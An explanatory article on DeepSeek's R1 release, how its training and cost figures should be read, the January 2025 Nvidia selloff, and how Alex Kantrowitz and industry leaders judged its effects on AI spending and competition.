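# Alex Kantrowitz's coverage of DeepSeek and the January 2025 shock to US AI labs

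## What DeepSeek released, and what its low cost figure measured

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that performed nearly as well as the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold, at a small fraction of the price to users. A week later, Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI labs rely on, lost about $600 billion in market value in a single day. The technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz covered the shock as it happened and later asked the heads of US labs the same questions. Readers can now compare the early judgments in his coverage with almost two years of events.

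Kantrowitz runs Big Technology, a newsletter and podcast on the technology industry. On Fridays, he and Ranjan Roy of the newsletter Margins discuss the week's news on the podcast. Their first discussion of R1, Big Technology Podcast's *DeepSeek Rises, Stargate Drama, OpenAI’s Operator Debuts* (2025), came out on January 24. The show notes list two questions that run through all of Kantrowitz's later coverage of the subject. The first is whether DeepSeek had invalidated the billions already invested in AI models. The second is whether Stargate, a new plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure, would test the limits of the scaling hypothesis, which holds that models keep improving predictably as computing power and data grow.

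In January 2025, people used "cheap" to describe both what DeepSeek spent on training and what it charged customers, often without saying which they meant.

### The company

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*, 2026). High-Flyer used AI in its trading and bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek on its own, partly because outside investors worried about the lack of a business model. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, the writer Kevin Xu called DeepSeek a "university-like AI research lab" with no pressure to commercialize.

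By January 2025, DeepSeek was already more than the hedge fund side project that press accounts often described. Patel and colleagues put its staff at about 150 that month and growing fast. DeepSeek has since taken outside money, and Griessel reports that the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL backed its latest funding round, of $15 billion.

### How V3 saves computation

R1 builds on DeepSeek-V3, a general language model released in December 2024. Most of the savings that drew attention in January came from V3.

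A language model handles text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes each new token using its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). This design is called a mixture of experts because most of the parameters are in small sub-networks called experts. In each mixture-of-experts layer, V3 scores 256 experts for the current token and runs the eight with the highest scores, plus one shared expert that handles every token. V3 therefore needs far less computation per token than it would if it used all its parameters.

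A known weakness of this design is that if the scoring keeps selecting the same few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. To counter this, DeepSeek made small adjustments to the selection scores after every training step, lowering them for overloaded experts and raising them for underloaded ones. It also compressed the record of earlier text that a model must keep in memory while it writes, which cut that memory by about 93%, according to Patel and colleagues. Much of the arithmetic used less precise 8-bit numbers.

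The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many chip-hours to train as V3. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, 11 times the 37 billion that V3 uses, so one would expect a gap of about that size.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in written steps before it answers. OpenAI had pioneered the approach only the year before, as Matt Sheehan noted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (2025).

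*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The problems came from mathematics, coding and logic, where a program can check the result by comparing the final number with the known solution or running the submitted code against tests. The researchers rewarded correct answers and the use of a required format for the reasoning and answer, but they did not grade the reasoning itself.

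At each step the model produced 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The training method then compared each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the correctness reward alone (1 or 0) has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so a correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the correct answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. An older method trains a second model, usually of similar size, to predict rewards. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for that model and the computation it requires.

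R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked and corrected its own work, which DeepSeek had not used worked examples to teach it. However, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that the training data for the base model, V3, already contained a lot of worked reasoning, and that some of the web pages in it included answers written by OpenAI's models.

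R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with thousands of readable examples. It then ran reinforcement learning again, fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 more examples, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

DeepSeek published R1 with open weights, meaning that anyone could download, run and adapt the trained parameters. People loosely call this open source, although DeepSeek did not release the training data. By September 2025 users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

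DeepSeek also used R1's outputs to train six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, a technique called distillation. Many in the US suspected that DeepSeek had also distilled OpenAI's models. The R1 researchers wrote that they had not deliberately included OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of V3's pre-training. According to the newsletter Stratechery, nobody knew for a fact whether DeepSeek had distilled US models, but it "would be odd" if the company had not. Distillation matters to the cost comparison because a lab that trains on a rival's outputs benefits from research it did not pay for.

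### R1 beside o1

These are the main results from the early 2025 *DeepSeek-R1* paper. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China.

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 65.9% | 63.4% |
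| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Codeforces | programming contest rating | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot | code editing | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The research institute Epoch AI counted 11 results that DeepSeek gave for both R1 and o1, and found o1 ahead on six. R1 was level with o1 in mathematics and contest programming, where DeepSeek could check answers automatically and in bulk, and well behind in factual recall and code editing. Patel and colleagues complained that DeepSeek left out benchmarks on which it did not lead, but the six results where o1 was ahead count against this. Their other objection is stronger. By the time R1 caught up with o1, which was already on sale, OpenAI had shown results from o3, a much stronger successor.

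### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. To estimate the training cost, it published the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) and multiplied it by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. It did the same for R1 in the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025.

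| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | At $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

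The two totals add up to about $5.9 million. In January 2025 only the V3 figure was available, and commentators mistook it for the cost of R1. O'Reilly Radar's *Biggest Doesn't Win*, for example, put R1's training cost at roughly $5 million. The September figure of $294,000 caused the opposite confusion, because it covered only the step from V3 to R1. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* attributed the whole sum to an 80-hour run on 512 chips, but that run accounts for only $82,000 of it.

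An independent check by Epoch AI found the V3 figure plausible, though some people had suspected DeepSeek of making it up. A standard rule puts training computation at six operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so Epoch AI calculated about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Doing that in the hours DeepSeek reported would take only about 23% of the chips' theoretical speed, which is unspectacular. Epoch AI also guessed that R1's own training cost about $1 million, more than three times what DeepSeek later disclosed. It had named the batch size as its biggest uncertainty, and the real batches were far smaller than it assumed.

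The figure is believable as the cost of a final training run, which is all DeepSeek claimed it was. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes from the figure the cost of "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one component to see how much it contributes.) The figure uses a rental rate for chips, so it also leaves out what DeepSeek paid to buy hardware. It doesn't include salaries or the cost of training the early R1-type model whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3. DeepSeek also mentions pilot experiments for R1 with a smaller model on A100 chips, but gives no cost for them.

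Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how large the omitted part is, but other companies' spending gives a sense of scale. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese lab Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share fell in that range, $5.9 million of final runs would imply a research computing total of roughly $26 million to $61 million. This is only an illustration, because DeepSeek is not in the sample and the percentages cover all the models a company released over about a year. Estimates for V3 run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

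US labs' budgets include costs that the $5.6 million figure leaves out, so the two aren't comparable. The gap is smaller between that figure and the cost of another model's final training run. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at tens of millions of dollars.

### What users paid

The price of inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers, is separate from the cost of training the model. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, about 3.7% of the $60 OpenAI charged for o1.

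Kantrowitz stressed this low price. In Big Technology's *Notes on DeepSeek*, he argued that no other detail about the model would matter as much as how cheap it made running AI, and the subtitle suggested that building with AI might now cost 5% of what it had a week before. According to the description of *Bonus* (2025), an extra Big Technology Podcast episode of January 27, DeepSeek matched OpenAI "at just 3-5% of the cost". That range fits the price ratio, but it would be difficult to derive from training costs because OpenAI had given no detailed figures. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in 2023 only that training its foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million.

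The 5% figure applies to developers who had been paying for o1. Those using cheaper models saved less or nothing. Patel and colleagues pointed out that Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1 and at a lower price.

They also believed that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers, and Epoch AI likewise attributed the price gap mostly to OpenAI's large markup and DeepSeek's thin one. DeepSeek's own numbers, published soon afterwards, are hard to reconcile with a thin margin. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek's service used an average of 226.75 machines with eight H800s each over 24 hours, which comes to $87,072 at $2 per chip-hour. The models generated 168 billion output tokens in the same period. At R1's price, those tokens alone would have brought in about $368,000.

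DeepSeek put its theoretical revenue for the day, including input tokens, at $562,027, a margin of 545% over cost. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* reports that real revenue was "substantially lower" because DeepSeek charged for only some of its services. The calculation also excludes research and salaries. Still, it suggests that paying customers more than covered the cost of the chips that served them, so the low price was probably not just a subsidy.

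### How many chips DeepSeek had

Patel and colleagues made the most detailed outside estimate. At the end of January 2025, they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s. They thought the rest were mostly H20s, a weaker model for China, many of which DeepSeek had ordered but not yet received. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost another $944 million.

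I would treat these as informed guesses.

The analysis qualifies its chip count with "we believe" and uses "confident" only for the claim that DeepSeek's spending on chips had passed $500 million. An excerpt at OODA Loop puts the cost of the servers at about $1.3 billion, while the later text puts it at $1.6 billion. High-Flyer also used the chips for trading.

Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, gave a similar-sounding figure of 50,000 H100s. This may not be independent support, because Stratechery guessed that Wang was repeating a November 2024 post in which Patel said DeepSeek had "over 50k Hopper GPUs", a category that includes the H800.

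DeepSeek itself has documented far fewer chips: 2,048 H800s for V3, 512 for R1 and an average of about 1,800 for serving users. These counts probably overlap, since DeepSeek moved machines from inference to research at night. They date from early 2025. By December 2026, DeepSeek was also running its models on Huawei's Ascend chips, as Chu reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026).

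Even if the $1.6 billion figure is right, it does not contradict the $5.6 million, because it is the price of a whole fleet that two companies shared, while the $5.6 million is the rent on 2,048 chips for less than two months.

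## Kantrowitz's first reports and the Nvidia selloff, January 24 to 27, 2025

Kantrowitz wrote about R1 several days before Nvidia's shares fell. Big Technology's *Money, Drama, and China* dates from the week of January 20, 2025, since he treats the release of R1 and the announcement of Stargate, which President Trump endorsed, as that week's headlines. In the subtitle, he wrote that R1 called into question the billions companies had spent building similar technology.

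R1 could reduce what US labs earned from the money they had already spent, since customers have less reason to pay OpenAI's prices when a rival gives a similar model away. Most of Stargate's money had not yet been spent, and it would go into data centers that could also run models built with DeepSeek's methods.

Kantrowitz and Roy led with R1 in their 57-minute podcast on Friday, January 24. Of the twelve topics in the Big Technology Podcast show notes, five concern DeepSeek and three concern Stargate. The hosts asked whether R1 had invalidated the investment in existing models, how it compared with the best models, and how it changed the AI rivalry between the US and China. They also asked whether Stargate's partners had the money they were promising. The notes list questions without answers, so they don't show which way either host leaned.

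The hosts' question about Stargate and the scaling hypothesis is directly relevant to R1. If models keep improving with more computing power, a lab can use DeepSeek's cost-saving methods on a much larger cluster to get a better model, which makes Stargate more valuable. If the returns level off, the extra chips add little and cheaper rivals catch up. R1 alone could not show which would happen, because DeepSeek had matched a model that already existed.

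Nvidia closed at $142.62 on Friday, January 24, according to California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*. DeepSeek had released R1 four days earlier and had published its $5.6 million figure for V3 in December.

### Siegler's essay and the emergency episode

Early on Monday, January 27, M.G. Siegler, who writes the newsletter Spyglass, published an essay on how R1 might affect the big technology companies. Kantrowitz then proposed an "emergency podcast" to him, which became that day's bonus episode.

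Siegler argued in *AI, Uh, Finds a Way* that new technologies set off a race to build infrastructure, and that spending climbs until something stops it because nobody can know how much it will take to win. Investors had largely overlooked how much companies were spending on AI because the promise of AI was lifting share prices. Now they had to ask whether DeepSeek had shown that the companies had already built enough.

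Meta's position looked embarrassing because it was spending tens of billions of dollars on open-weight models, and DeepSeek had made one at a cost Siegler described as "a lot closer to $0". Marc Andreessen, who sat on Meta's board, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". But Siegler thought Meta would fare better than its peers. Its plan did not depend on charging for models, so it could cut its spending fairly quickly if the spending proved unnecessary.

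Google, Microsoft and OpenAI planned to charge for AI, and a good free model threatened that business. OpenAI had a strong brand and a popular product, but Siegler thought Google and Microsoft were less protected. Microsoft was spending about $80 billion that year, a figure that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had been promoting and might come to regret. Siegler thought Nadella was lucky, and perhaps farsighted, to have let Oracle and others take on the cost of OpenAI's Stargate.

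Siegler saw two possible outcomes for Nvidia. If all the large technology companies cut their spending at once, its share price would collapse and pull much of the market down. If the Jevons paradox held, meaning that more efficient use of a resource raises total consumption of it, Nvidia would be fine because far more people would be running AI on its chips.

Siegler compares all of Meta's AI spending with the cost of a single final training run, so the real gap was smaller than he implies. His point about Google and Microsoft still holds, because a free model undercuts a paid one whatever it cost to make.

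Siegler also explained why none of these companies could safely cut back yet. They had already committed much of the money, and there was a real chance that DeepSeek was "just a blip", in which case a company that cut its spending would fall behind rivals that hadn't. The sensible course was to keep spending while trying to reproduce DeepSeek's methods and test whether they worked at a larger scale.

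If that is right, Nvidia's orders were safe for the time being, and any fall in its shares had to reflect worries about later years. Siegler had already raised one of those worries in the essay, wondering whether servers bought for pre-training, the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, would be as useful once most of the work was inference. Siegler added that infrastructure from past booms had proved valuable, but often not to the companies that paid for it.

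Siegler (2026) recalled a year later in *DeepSought* that he and Kantrowitz recorded their conversation just before US markets opened, so they were discussing the selloff without yet knowing its size. About 34 minutes in, by his account, they reached what he suspected was the main lesson, that DeepSeek's model would matter less than the wake-up call it gave to the companies in charge. The industry had been so focused on scaling that it had stopped looking for other ways to make progress.

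A couple of days after the recording, Siegler wrote that it hardly mattered whether DeepSeek was embellishing its costs, because the reaction from investors and startups had shown there was room to think differently. The reaction did show that people were ready to believe in cheaper methods, but a falling share price was not technical evidence that those methods would work for the next generation of models.

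### What fell on January 27

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on Monday, January 27, their biggest drop since March 2020. A Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore put the loss in market value at $589 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock market history. California Insider reported $593.7 billion, a small difference that could come from using a different share count. The previous record was also Nvidia's, a loss of about $279 billion in September 2024. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% and the Nasdaq 100 almost 3%.

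Before the selloff, Nvidia's shares had risen 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW. The table below adds figures from Fortune (2025) and the chart site Voronoi.

| Company | Business | Change on the day | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −17% | The Edge Singapore |
| Broadcom | chips | −17% | NBC DFW |
| TSMC | makes chips for other companies | more than −15% | Fortune |
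| ASML | machines for making chips | nearly −8% | Fortune |
| Oracle | data centers, Stargate partner | −14% | NBC DFW |
| Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Super Micro | servers | at least −5.8% each | NBC DFW |
| Constellation Energy | electricity | −20% | Fortune |
| Vistra | electricity | more than −25% | Fortune |
| Microsoft | software and cloud computing | −2.1% | Voronoi |
| Apple | consumer devices | +3.2% | Voronoi |

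Fortune reports larger falls than CNBC for Broadcom (over 19%) and Oracle (roughly 15%), so some of Fortune's figures may come from earlier in the trading day.

The two power companies lost a larger share of their value than Nvidia did. Fortune notes that both had been among the ten best performers in the S&P 500 in 2024 because investors expected data centers to need enormous amounts of electricity. Their fall suggests that investors expected less computing overall, not just that Nvidia would lose business to another chipmaker.

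Microsoft, which Siegler had thought badly exposed, lost only 2.1%, much less than the companies that sold equipment and electricity for the AI boom. Investors may have seen Microsoft, one of those companies' biggest customers, mainly as a buyer of computing. A company that spends $80 billion a year on infrastructure benefits if it needs less of it, even if it then can't charge as much for its AI products.

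Nvidia could also have fallen 17% while investors still had a lot of doubt about DeepSeek and did not believe that the AI boom was over. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a general cut in spending, the bad outcome in Siegler's essay, would have halved Nvidia's value, and that investors had previously given it no weight. A fall of that size would then only have required them to raise its probability to about one in three.

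### Cheap to train or cheap to use

Newspapers tied the selloff to the cost of training. On *DeepSeek Prompts a Rethink*, a Tech Policy Press podcast recorded that day, host Justin Hendrix read out the Wall Street Journal's explanation that DeepSeek could train a sophisticated model at a fraction of its Silicon Valley rivals' cost. The 3-5% figure in the description of Kantrowitz's bonus episode instead fits the prices users paid.

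Cheaper training and cheaper use affect Nvidia differently. If a lab can train an equally good model with fewer chips, it may buy fewer, unless it uses the savings to train a better one. Lower prices for using a model bring in more users and longer tasks, and that added use requires chips. A reader who shared Kantrowitz's emphasis on the price of use therefore had less reason to sell Nvidia stock than one who had seen only the Journal's account.

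Axios' *DeepSeek erodes AI industry's "size is everything" faith* called the industry's belief in scale the selloff's first big casualty. Sam Altman had written the year before that AI gets "predictably better with scale". But OpenAI's latest advance, the reasoning model o1, had come from longer reasoning rather than a bigger model. Axios still expected the labs to keep buying Nvidia's chips and building data centers, though perhaps fewer than people had assumed before that Monday.

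Nvidia drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Its January statement, quoted in *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff* (Nolan, 2025), lists three ways more computing improves AI: pre-training, post-training (the later stage that refines a model) and "test-time scaling", meaning more computation while the model answers. A reasoning model that writes 5,000 tokens of working before a 500-token answer produces eleven times as much text as a model that answers straight away. If people come to prefer reasoning models, the need for chips can grow even when the models stay the same size.

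### Huang's reply

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made no public comment until February, when he praised R1 in a recorded interview with DDN, an Nvidia partner. He said investors had reacted to the model as if to say "Oh my gosh, AI is finished". In his view, they wrongly assumed that pre-training was the only expensive stage and that the finished model was cheap to use. Cheaper pre-training therefore looked to them like the end of heavy demand for chips. Huang said that post-training, where models learn to reason, was the next area to scale up and would take a huge amount of computing.

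Huang had an obvious interest in saying so, and R1 was weak evidence for the claim about post-training, since turning V3 into R1 had taken only about 5% as many GPU-hours as training V3. But Huang was talking about future models, and R1's reinforcement learning had raised scores a great deal for very little money, which gave labs a reason to try more of it. The argument about inference was stronger from the start, because it depended only on the long answers that reasoning models were already writing.

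### The share price since

By the time Nolan reported the interview on February 21, Nvidia had recovered most of its losses. Siegler remembers the shares staying somewhat depressed until the summer. Later in 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion, and in January 2026 Siegler called the DeepSeek drop "simply a buying opportunity".

Nvidia's shares reached $243.37 in October 2026, which valued the company at about $5.88 trillion, according to IANS's *Nvidia loses $1.57 trillion in market value amid AI growth fears* (2026). On November 20 they closed at $125.53, and the week's loss of about $901 billion was the largest on record for any company, according to Phillips's *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008* (2026). That price was 12% below the close on the Friday before the DeepSeek selloff and 6% above the close on the day of the selloff.

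Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, attributes a later fall in Nvidia's shares to a scandal that had forced Huang out, tighter credit, fears that AI spending was unsustainable, and news that day of an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting. DeepSeek had little to do with it. Investors in January 2025 had feared that cheap models would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, but almost two years later the company had just reported runaway demand. Siegler's more general worry, about a spending race in which nobody knows how much is enough, persisted.

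On Monday, November 23, Nvidia's shares rose 31% to $164.50 on Huang's reinstatement, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026). Hong (2026) noted in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* that about a quarter of Nvidia's market value that day came from the rise after the announcement. That one-day gain was larger than the loss R1 had caused.

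Nvidia's loss on January 27, 2025 still appears to be the one-day record. Siegler confirmed in January 2026 that it stood. Based on the share count implied by the IANS figures, the 14% fall on November 20, 2026 was worth about $490 billion, some $100 billion less than Nvidia lost over DeepSeek.

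## What cheaper models did to spending and to competition between labs, from January 31, 2025

By Friday, January 31, four days after the selloff, Kantrowitz and Roy had moved on to who would gain or lose from cheaper models. Eight of the ten topics in the show notes for Big Technology Podcast's *DeepSeek's Fallout For AI Companies, OpenAI’s Path Forward, Siri Somehow Got Worse* (2025) concern DeepSeek's effects. They include "the four areas of margin in AI", whether OpenAI could do without the lead in building models, what R1 meant for Anthropic, why Amazon was happy, whether Nvidia should be taking the worst of it, and Jevons paradox. The notes don't include the hosts' conclusions.

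### Who would keep the profits

A company earns a margin where it can charge more than its costs. The notes don't name the four areas, but they are probably chips, cloud computing, models and applications, since the other topics name companies in the first three. Kantrowitz had already favored applications in the January 27 issue of Big Technology, headlined "Generative AI is All About the Applications Now". If running a model costs far less, what people build with it matters more. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, similarly argued in *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek’s Big Week* that open-weight models were turning AI models into a commodity and creating openings for application builders.

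A commentary in Fortune (2025) on the day of the episode argued that the biggest threat was to OpenAI and Anthropic, because price wars would undercut their hopes of profit, while people would still need Nvidia's chips.

Anthropic looked more exposed to cheaper models than OpenAI, which had ChatGPT and its large consumer audience. Most of Anthropic's revenue came through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use its models. A developer can replace the model behind an app without the app's users having to change anything.

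Amazon had reason to be pleased with R1, since it rents out computing whichever model a customer picks. Del Rey (2025) reported in *Amazon is jumping on the DeepSeek wave* that, ten days after R1's release, Amazon's cloud division was offering it in a marketplace of more than 100 models. Ankur Mehrotra, a director there, told Del Rey that R1's rise confirmed the company's view that no one model would meet every customer's needs. But Amazon also had something to lose, because it had invested $8 billion in Anthropic.

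### Jevons paradox in numbers

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption had risen as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for the cheaper power. Microsoft's Satya Nadella applied the idea to DeepSeek during the selloff, writing "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicting that use of AI would skyrocket.

Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) explains that the Jevons paradox holds only if demand responds strongly enough to price. o1's price of $60 per million output tokens was 27.4 times R1's $2.19, so a developer who had spent $60 on a million o1 tokens would have to use 27.4 million R1 tokens to spend the same amount. If the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly demand responds to price, is a constant *e*, the price cut multiplies use by 27.4 to the power *e*.

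| Elasticity | Use after the price cut | Customers' total spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5.2 times as high | falls by 81% |
| 1 | 27.4 times as high | stays the same |
| 1.5 | 143 times as high | rises to 5.2 times |

But Jevons was writing about tons of coal, and the equivalent here is chip time, not money spent on tokens. The two can move in opposite directions because some of the gap between o1's $60 price and R1's $2.19 came from OpenAI's larger markup. Suppose, for illustration, that R1 needed a fifth of o1's chip time per token. A sixfold rise in use would then increase demand for chips by 20%, while customers' spending on tokens fell by 78%. Nvidia and the cloud companies could profit during a price war that ruined the labs, at least until the labs could no longer afford to rent chips.

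The Kent Clark Center doubted that even the tech giants would find much comfort in the paradox. It called the idea that demand would soar enough "at best, questionable", and said share prices also reflected expectations of near-monopoly profits, which a more competitive market would threaten.

### What companies spent

Meta and Microsoft reaffirmed within days of the selloff that they would spend tens of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure that year, according to Blockworks. A February opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (2025) cited a projection that the major tech companies would invest more than $1 trillion by 2029, and argued that DeepSeek probably wouldn't change their plans much.

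That projection soon looked low. By December 2025, OpenAI had made more than $1 trillion in infrastructure commitments. In February 2026, Amazon announced capital spending of about $200 billion, according to TBPN's *Chip Bottleneck vs. Energy Bottleneck, Amazon's $200B Capex, Big Tech Earnings* (2026). That was about two and a half times what Microsoft had planned to spend in 2025. Kantrowitz said on the Big Technology Podcast that OpenAI, which had raised $6.6 billion in 2024, was closing a $110 billion round by early 2026. Commitments are spread over several years, so they overstate what companies had spent by then, but planned spending was clearly rising.

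Growing spending on AI as it gets cheaper fits the paradox, but it doesn't show that R1 caused the growth. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate the day after R1 came out, too soon for it to be a response, and Microsoft had set its budget before R1's release.

Better models can raise demand for chips without any price cut, which is another difficulty with giving falling prices the credit. In a July 2025 interview, Kantrowitz told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that some developers were paying more than ever to use Anthropic's newer models. Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit had told Kantrowitz that the price per token had stopped falling. Yet Amodei said Anthropic's revenue had grown from $1 billion to perhaps $4.5 billion in half a year, according to the transcript published by The Singju Post (2025). Customers were buying more because the models had become better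 at valuable work, especially programming.

Amodei expected both kinds of growth. He thought the price of any given level of intelligence would fall, while the price of the best available model would probably stay about the same.

### "It's not free"

Kantrowitz then asked Amodei the question about Anthropic that had come up in his January episode. People had told Kantrowitz that open source models might eventually get good enough for customers to replace Anthropic's model with a free one.

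Amodei called open source a "red herring" and said, "I don't think it mattered that DeepSeek is open source." Open-source software improves because many people can read the code and add to it, but nobody can read a model's parameters that way, so he thought models didn't benefit from openness in the same way. He also noted that closed labs increasingly let customers fine-tune models in the cloud, an ability that had been one of the attractions of open weights. When a new model came out, he asked only whether it was better than Anthropic's at the things that mattered.

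Kantrowitz began to object that such a model was free and cheap to run. "It's not free," Amodei replied, saying that someone has to pay for inference and someone has to make it fast.

Amodei was right that running a free model still requires paying for chips. But the $2.19 DeepSeek charged for R1 already included inference, and DeepSeek's own figures suggest that it more than covered the cost of the chips. Amodei's answer also leaves out how openness affects price. Anthropic decides who may sell Claude, whereas anyone with enough chips can sell R1. Amazon and the chipmaker Cerebras were offering it within two weeks, and Microsoft had said it would too. Competition between hosts pushes the price toward the cost of running the model. A rival's openness may not indicate its quality, but it matters a good deal to what Anthropic can charge once the two companies' models are equally good.

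Earlier in the interview, Amodei gave an example with invented numbers that shows how much this could hurt. A lab spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. That year the lab spends $1 billion on its next model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. In 2025 the lab spends $10 billion on a third model. The lab loses $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025, although each model earns back twice its training cost. Amodei used the example to argue that such losses are an investment in growth.

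If an equally good open model appears halfway through 2024 and takes the rest of the sales, the first model earns $100 million and only breaks even, and the lab has a harder time persuading investors to fund the next one. Each extra month before a cheap rival catches up is worth a lot of money to a lab with this business model.

### Altman's code red

Kantrowitz interviewed Sam Altman at OpenAI's headquarters in December 2025. Google's Gemini 3 had just prompted a "code red" at OpenAI, an order to put other projects aside and improve the product. In *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win* (2025), Kantrowitz told Altman that, for the first time he could remember, OpenAI didn't seem to have a clear lead. The hosts had asked in January whether the company could be fine without one.

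Altman said that OpenAI's code reds were "relatively low stakes" and that DeepSeek had set one off earlier in the year. He said Gemini 3 hadn't done the damage OpenAI feared but, like DeepSeek, had exposed weaknesses in its "product offering strategy". According to *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO* (Rogelberg, 2025), he expected to declare one or two code reds a year for a long time.

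Altman talked about the product, whereas investors in January had worried about the cost of training. DeepSeek's app had displaced ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store the week of the selloff, so OpenAI had reason to worry about consumers as well as developers. That threat had passed by January 2026, when DeepSeek's app was outside the top 500 in the US store and ChatGPT was back at number one, as Siegler noted.

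Altman described to Kantrowitz a strategy of getting people to use OpenAI's products, then keeping them there by having the best models. On that view, OpenAI can survive being a few months behind a rival, but staying behind for long would be dangerous.

### Was it an overreaction?

A year after R1, Siegler called the DeepSeek moment "more of a hiccup". The big companies were not spending less, and one could argue that R1 had only highlighted what was going to happen anyway. At Davos that month, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called the response "a massive overreaction in the West" and put the best Chinese work about six months behind the US. Epoch AI estimated the gap at about seven months on average, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China’s open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026).

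Hassabis leads one of the labs whose position R1 had called into question, so he had an interest in playing R1 down. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French lab Mistral, had an interest in the opposite view, and called the idea that China was behind a "fairy tale". Mensch also appeared on Kantrowitz's Big Technology Podcast, in the episode *Who Wins if AI Models Commoditize?*, to talk about how AI companies would make money once no leading model was better than the others. The episode's description presents the shift from better models to applications as already under way, which is close to what Kantrowitz had written on the day of the selloff.

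Kantrowitz was also a guest on an episode of Big Picture Science, the SETI Institute's radio show, about whether R1 had significantly changed how AI would develop. The episode's description mentions the "Sputnik moment" comparison and the fear that malicious actors would exploit an open model, but doesn't attribute either to him.

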